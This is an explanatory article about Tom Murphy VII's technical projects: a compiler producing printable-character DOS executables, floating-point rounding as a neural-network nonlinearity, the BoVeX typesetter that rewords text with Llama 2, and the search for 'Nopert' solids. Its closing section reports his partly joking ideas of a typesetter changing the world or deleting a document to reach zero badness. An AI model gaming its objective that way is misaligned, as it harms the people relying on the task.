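In *ZM~~ # PRinty# C with ABC!* (2017), Murphy presented ABC, a compiler that turns C programs into executable files containing only printable characters. Most executable files look like gibberish in a text editor because only 95 of the 256 possible bytes stand for characters that print reliably. He wrote ABC in Standard ML, a relative of the language he designed for his doctorate.

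The restriction applies to the instructions as well as the data. On x86 processors, the kind in most PCs, the byte 64 is both the character @ and an instruction to add 1 to a register, one of the few slots where a processor holds the numbers it is working on. ABC can't use any instruction that contains an unprintable byte, which rules out:

- MOV, which copies a number from one place to another
- INT, which a program uses to request something from the operating system
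- CALL, which runs a function
- OR, a basic operation on bits
- any jump to an earlier point in the program

In an older trick, the program starts with printable instructions that change later parts of it into unprintable instructions as it runs. Murphy considered this too easy and didn't allow it.

He replaced MOV with three instructions. Here they copy a number from memory into the register AX, and the right-hand column gives the characters that appear in the file:

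```
AND AX <- 0x2020          %, space, space
AND AX <- 0x4040          %@@
XOR AX <- [EBP+0x20]      g3E, space
```

The first two instructions set AX to zero. AND keeps a 1 only where both numbers have a 1, and the hexadecimal numbers 0x2020 and 0x4040 have no 1s in the same places, so AX has no 1s left after both steps. XOR then writes a 1 wherever AX and the number in memory differ. Because AX is all zeros, that is wherever the number in memory has a 1, so AX becomes a copy of it.

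Ending a program was harder, because DOS programs normally do it with INT. But when the processor reaches an illegal instruction, it also interrupts the program and looks in memory for the address of the code to run next. An ABC program starts by replacing that address with the address of DOS's own services. To finish, it runs an illegal instruction whose bytes spell "cya", and DOS shuts it down. This works only once per run, which is enough for exiting.

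Loops depend on another quirk. A program's code sits in a block of 65,536 bytes, and a jump past the end wraps around to the beginning, so an ABC program can return to earlier code by jumping forward until it wraps around.

Executable files for Windows, macOS and Linux all need unprintable bytes in their headers, so ABC produces files for DOS, the main PC operating system of the 1980s. A DOS header must include the length of a certain table, written in two bytes. The smallest number that two printable bytes can express is 8,224, so Murphy filled the table with 8,224 copies of the same useless entry.

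The paper is itself one of these programs, and it plays music when run in DOS. It has exactly 20 pages and 409,600 bytes. Its odd title is part of the header, and the table fills more than a page with the string `~~Q(`. Another programmer got it running on a Linux computer in 2024 after a few repairs.

### Neural networks from addition and scaling

Murphy's 2023 paper, "GradIEEEnt half decent", relies on a technicality in computer arithmetic. Each layer of a neural network multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights and adds the results, then usually applies a nonlinear function, one whose graph isn't a straight line. A common choice replaces every negative number with zero. Murphy left out the nonlinear function and used only addition and multiplication by a constant.

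This should fail, because a chain of linear steps is itself linear. If one layer calculates y = ax + b and the next calculates z = cy + d, then:

z = c(ax + b) + d = (ca)x + (cb + d)

A single layer could have done the same, so the extra layers add nothing. Such a network can't compute whether exactly one of two switches is on. If the inputs are 0 for off and 1 for on, any linear function f satisfies f(0,0) + f(1,1) = f(0,1) + f(1,0). The correct outputs, 1 when exactly one switch is on and 0 otherwise, would make the left side 0 and the right side 2.

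The argument assumes exact numbers, but *Non-linearities in floating point arithmetic* (2025), an account of the project, explains that computers round. Computers usually store fractions in an IEEE 754 format, which holds a limited number of digits, so larger numbers are rounded more coarsely. In half precision, the 16-bit version, the available numbers between 1,024 and 2,048 are 1 apart. Adding 1,024 to 0.4 therefore gives 1,024, and subtracting 1,024 then gives 0. The same two steps turn 0.8 into 1. The steps would cancel out in exact arithmetic, but here they round the input to a whole number, so their graph is a staircase.

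A staircase is enough to solve the problem of the two switches:

| Switch 1 | Switch 2 | s = sum of the two | r = (0.4s + 1,024) − 1,024 | s − 2r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

With exact arithmetic, the last column would just be a fifth of s.

Murphy wasn't the first to use rounding this way. OpenAI's *Nonlinear computation in deep linear networks* (2017) had already described trainable networks whose only nonlinear function was the rounding. Such networks are awkward to train with the usual method, gradient descent (the source of Murphy's pun). It uses formulas to calculate how a small change in each weight would affect the error, and in those formulas, adding and subtracting 1,024 has no effect. OpenAI's researchers instead used evolution strategies, which try random changes to the weights and favor those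 that help. They reported that their networks could solve "non-trivial problems".

Murphy's home page lists "my new, worse way to do machine learning", which is almost certainly this project. An ordinary nonlinear function takes little compute and is easy to train with, so nobody has a practical reason to replace it with rounding errors.

### BoVeX

Murphy's 2024 project began with a guide to finishing the video game *Super Metroid* quickly. The guide's writer had noticed that a few lines of plain text happened to be the same length, liked how they looked, and reworded all 28 pages until every line matched. Murphy automated this kind of rewording in an afternoon with about 300 lines of code and a language model.

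A language model gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Murphy's program prompted the model to reword a paragraph and chose tokens at random according to their probabilities. If a line didn't end at exactly the right length, the program went back to the start of the line and tried again. When the same failed lines kept coming up, it raised the probabilities of unlikely tokens.

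That worked only for fonts in which every character has the same width. For ordinary fonts he built a complete typesetting system, BoVeX, and described it in "Badness 0", a paper in the Association for Computational Heresy's *A Record of the Proceedings of SIGBOVIK 2024*. BoVeX has about 33,000 lines of code, most of which implement a new programming language in the ML family.

Badness is a score for how ugly a layout is. Nominally, it is the area, in square points, of whatever falls outside its intended space. Murphy scaled it up for worse faults, such as overlapping text, and down for minor ones, such as wide gaps between words, choosing the factors by feel.

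To find the line breaks with the least badness, he used an approach from Donald Knuth, the computer scientist who created the typesetting system TeX. It treats words as rigid boxes and the spaces between them as stretchable glue. A paragraph has exponentially many combinations of breaks. But once a line has ended after a particular word, the best layout for the remaining words doesn't depend on the earlier lines, so the program can work out that layout once and reuse it.

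TeX can adjust the spaces and hyphenate words, and BoVeX can also change the wording. It uses Meta's Llama 2 model to generate many versions of a paragraph, then lays out each one. It weighs the badness of each version against a second score, semantic loss.

For each token in a new version, the program adds up the probabilities of all the tokens that were more likely than the one it chose. Semantic loss is the average of these sums. After the words "SIGBOVIK is an", for example, the model gave "annual" a probability of 69.8%, "April" 3.8%, "ac" 3.2% and "academic" 2.9%. The sum is 0 for "annual" and about 0.77 for "academic". If "academic" were the only one of ten tokens that wasn't the model's top choice, the loss would be about 0.08.

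The person writing the document decides how much semantic loss to accept for a better layout. Murphy published the paper twice in the same volume to show the difference. "Knuth's version" allows very little loss. "Epsom's version", named after a slide on which somebody misspelled the dummy text "lorem ipsum", puts appearance first.

Some of the damage in Epsom's version is easy to miss. In Knuth's version, BoVeX doesn't support page numbers, which is good because the SIGBOVIK committee forbids them. Epsom's version swaps the two, so that BoVeX forbids page numbers and the committee doesn't support them. In another passage, Murphy lists his worries about AI and then writes that, on the other hand, the technology is "pretty neat". Epsom's version puts the neat technology on the one hand and Murphy's love of playing with words on the other, so the contrast with his worries is lost.

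Semantic loss is a poor measure of errors like these because it measures how probable the wording is, not whether the meaning is preserved. A false sentence in predictable words can score better than a true one in unusual words.

BoVeX also needs more than 128 gigabytes of memory, and rewording a long paper can take hours or days. Rounding causes trouble here too, because the computer does many of the model's calculations in parallel and in no fixed order. The errors therefore vary, and the same text can produce slightly different probabilities the second time. Murphy found this unsatisfying but not serious, and cited his 2023 paper.

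### The search for Noperts

His geometry project started from a problem from the late 1600s, when Prince Rupert of the Rhine won a bet that a cube could pass through a straight tunnel in another cube of the same size. The mathematician John Wallis proved him right in 1693, as Quanta Magazine recounted in its 2025 article.

The proof compares shadows. A cube lying flat under a light casts a square shadow, and a cube with one corner pointing straight up casts a regular hexagon. If the cube's edges are 1 unit long, the largest square that fits in the hexagon has sides of about 1.035. The square shadow therefore fits inside the hexagonal one, and a tunnel cut through the tilted cube in the direction of the light can let another cube of the same size through. About a century later, Pieter Nieuwland found a better angle, which lets through a cube 6% larger than the one with the tunnel.

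Any convex solid, meaning one without dents, can be tested the same way, by turning two copies in different directions and checking whether one shadow fits strictly inside the other. Mathematicians and hobbyists had found tunnels through so many solids that some of them conjectured every convex solid with flat faces has one. Murphy coined the word "Nopert" for a solid without such a tunnel.

Starting in 2024, he generated hundreds of millions of solids and searched them for tunnels. Some were random, some had all their corners on a sphere, and some had special symmetries. He made others by taking a solid with a known tunnel and moving one corner to block it. The search quickly found tunnels through nearly all of them.

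Murphy's searches found no tunnel through the snub cube, which has 6 square faces and 32 triangular ones. He then tried to prove that it was a Nopert, but couldn't. Failed searches can't settle the question, because a solid can point in infinitely many directions and a computer can check only some of them. But searches usually found a tunnel through other solids almost at once, so the few exceptions looked like possible Noperts. Benjamin Grimmer, a mathematician at Johns Hopkins University, ran a computer search on another exception, the 62-faced rhombicosidodecahedron, for two weeks without finding a tunnel.

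In August 2025, Jakob Steininger and Sergey Yurkevich proved that Noperts exist. They had suspected this since 2021, before Murphy began his search. Their solid has 90 corners and 152 faces, and they named it the Noperthedron, after Murphy's word "Nopert".

They described every way of turning the two copies by a set of angles and divided all the possibilities into about 18 million small blocks. They then ruled out each block with one of two theorems:

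- The global theorem covers cases where one shadow sticks out well beyond the other. A small turn can't bring it back inside, so one failed test rules out all the nearby angles as well.
- The local theorem covers cases where the copies point in almost the same direction, so that the shadows nearly match. It requires three suitable corners on the edge of the shadow, forming a triangle around its center. Any small turn then pushes at least one of the three outward, and the shadow can't fit.

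All the earlier candidates have at least one shadow without three suitable corners, so the local theorem doesn't apply to them. Steininger and Yurkevich checked hundreds of known solids, found none that worked, and then wrote a program to design one. In October 2025 the rhombicosidodecahedron was still an open case, and their method had not settled the snub cube.

Murphy's contribution was therefore the name and a large body of evidence that Noperts are rare. He told Quanta that mathematicians were now "on sound footing to study other shapes". The Association for Computational Heresy's *A Record of the Proceedings of SIGBOVIK 2025* includes a 27-page paper, "Some upsetting things about shapes", which appears to be his account of the search. He released a video about it in September 2025.

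### His views on AI

Murphy's clearest statement about AI is in "Badness 0", from March 2024. Of its two versions, Knuth's version is the more reliable guide to his views, because the language model had more freedom to reword his opinions in the other.

In that version, printed in the Association for Computational Heresy's 2024 proceedings, he called large language models irritating because they are "so buzzwordy" and yet, unlike most such trends, "actually substantive". He was impressed that they wrote fluently, handled completely new situations and often beat specialized systems developed over decades. He was writing about models like Llama 2, which are far weaker than today's.

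"So many things about 'AI' distress me," he went on. He worried that it would devalue human creativity, that spam and disinformation would ruin the knowledge people had built up, and that wealth would become extremely concentrated. He also worried about having to compete with machines that work tirelessly and thousands of times faster than people. He took some comfort in the possible benefits, such as help with climate change. But he thought AI was already too useful economically for anyone to ignore, even if it never became as careful as Knuth.

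He still enjoyed experimenting with the models and wanted to make programming with them fun. He disliked the usual way, which he described as pasting in other people's examples on top of a mountain of software that nobody can understand. He had earlier made a similar complaint about programmers who just tape together code that other people wrote.

In a partly joking passage, Murphy noted that Llama was available to anyone who agreed not to destroy the world with it, and thought it would be funny if something with that name did. The destruction he had in mind was endless spam, or companies cutting costs by building critical infrastructure on a language model. He wrote that most of the "safety" measures amounted to politely asking the model to recite "its daily affirmations" before it started work. His complaint about weak safeguards seems sincere, but it is harder to tell how serious he was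 in forecasting that it would be "at least months" before anyone had to worry.

Other passages are plainly jokes. He suggested that a future BoVeX could improve a layout by changing the world to make the reworded text true. His example was a sentence about the number of paperclips in the universe, which might look better with a much larger number. This alludes to a well-known thought experiment in which an AI built to make paperclips turns everything into them. He also pointed out that the easiest way to get zero badness is to delete the whole document, much like his Nintendo program's approach to Tetris.

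The jokes show that Murphy knew these ideas, but not how seriously he took them. In the paper, he takes no position on AI regulation or on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. The dangers he discusses seriously are mostly social and economic, and he doesn't say whether he thinks AI could escape human control.
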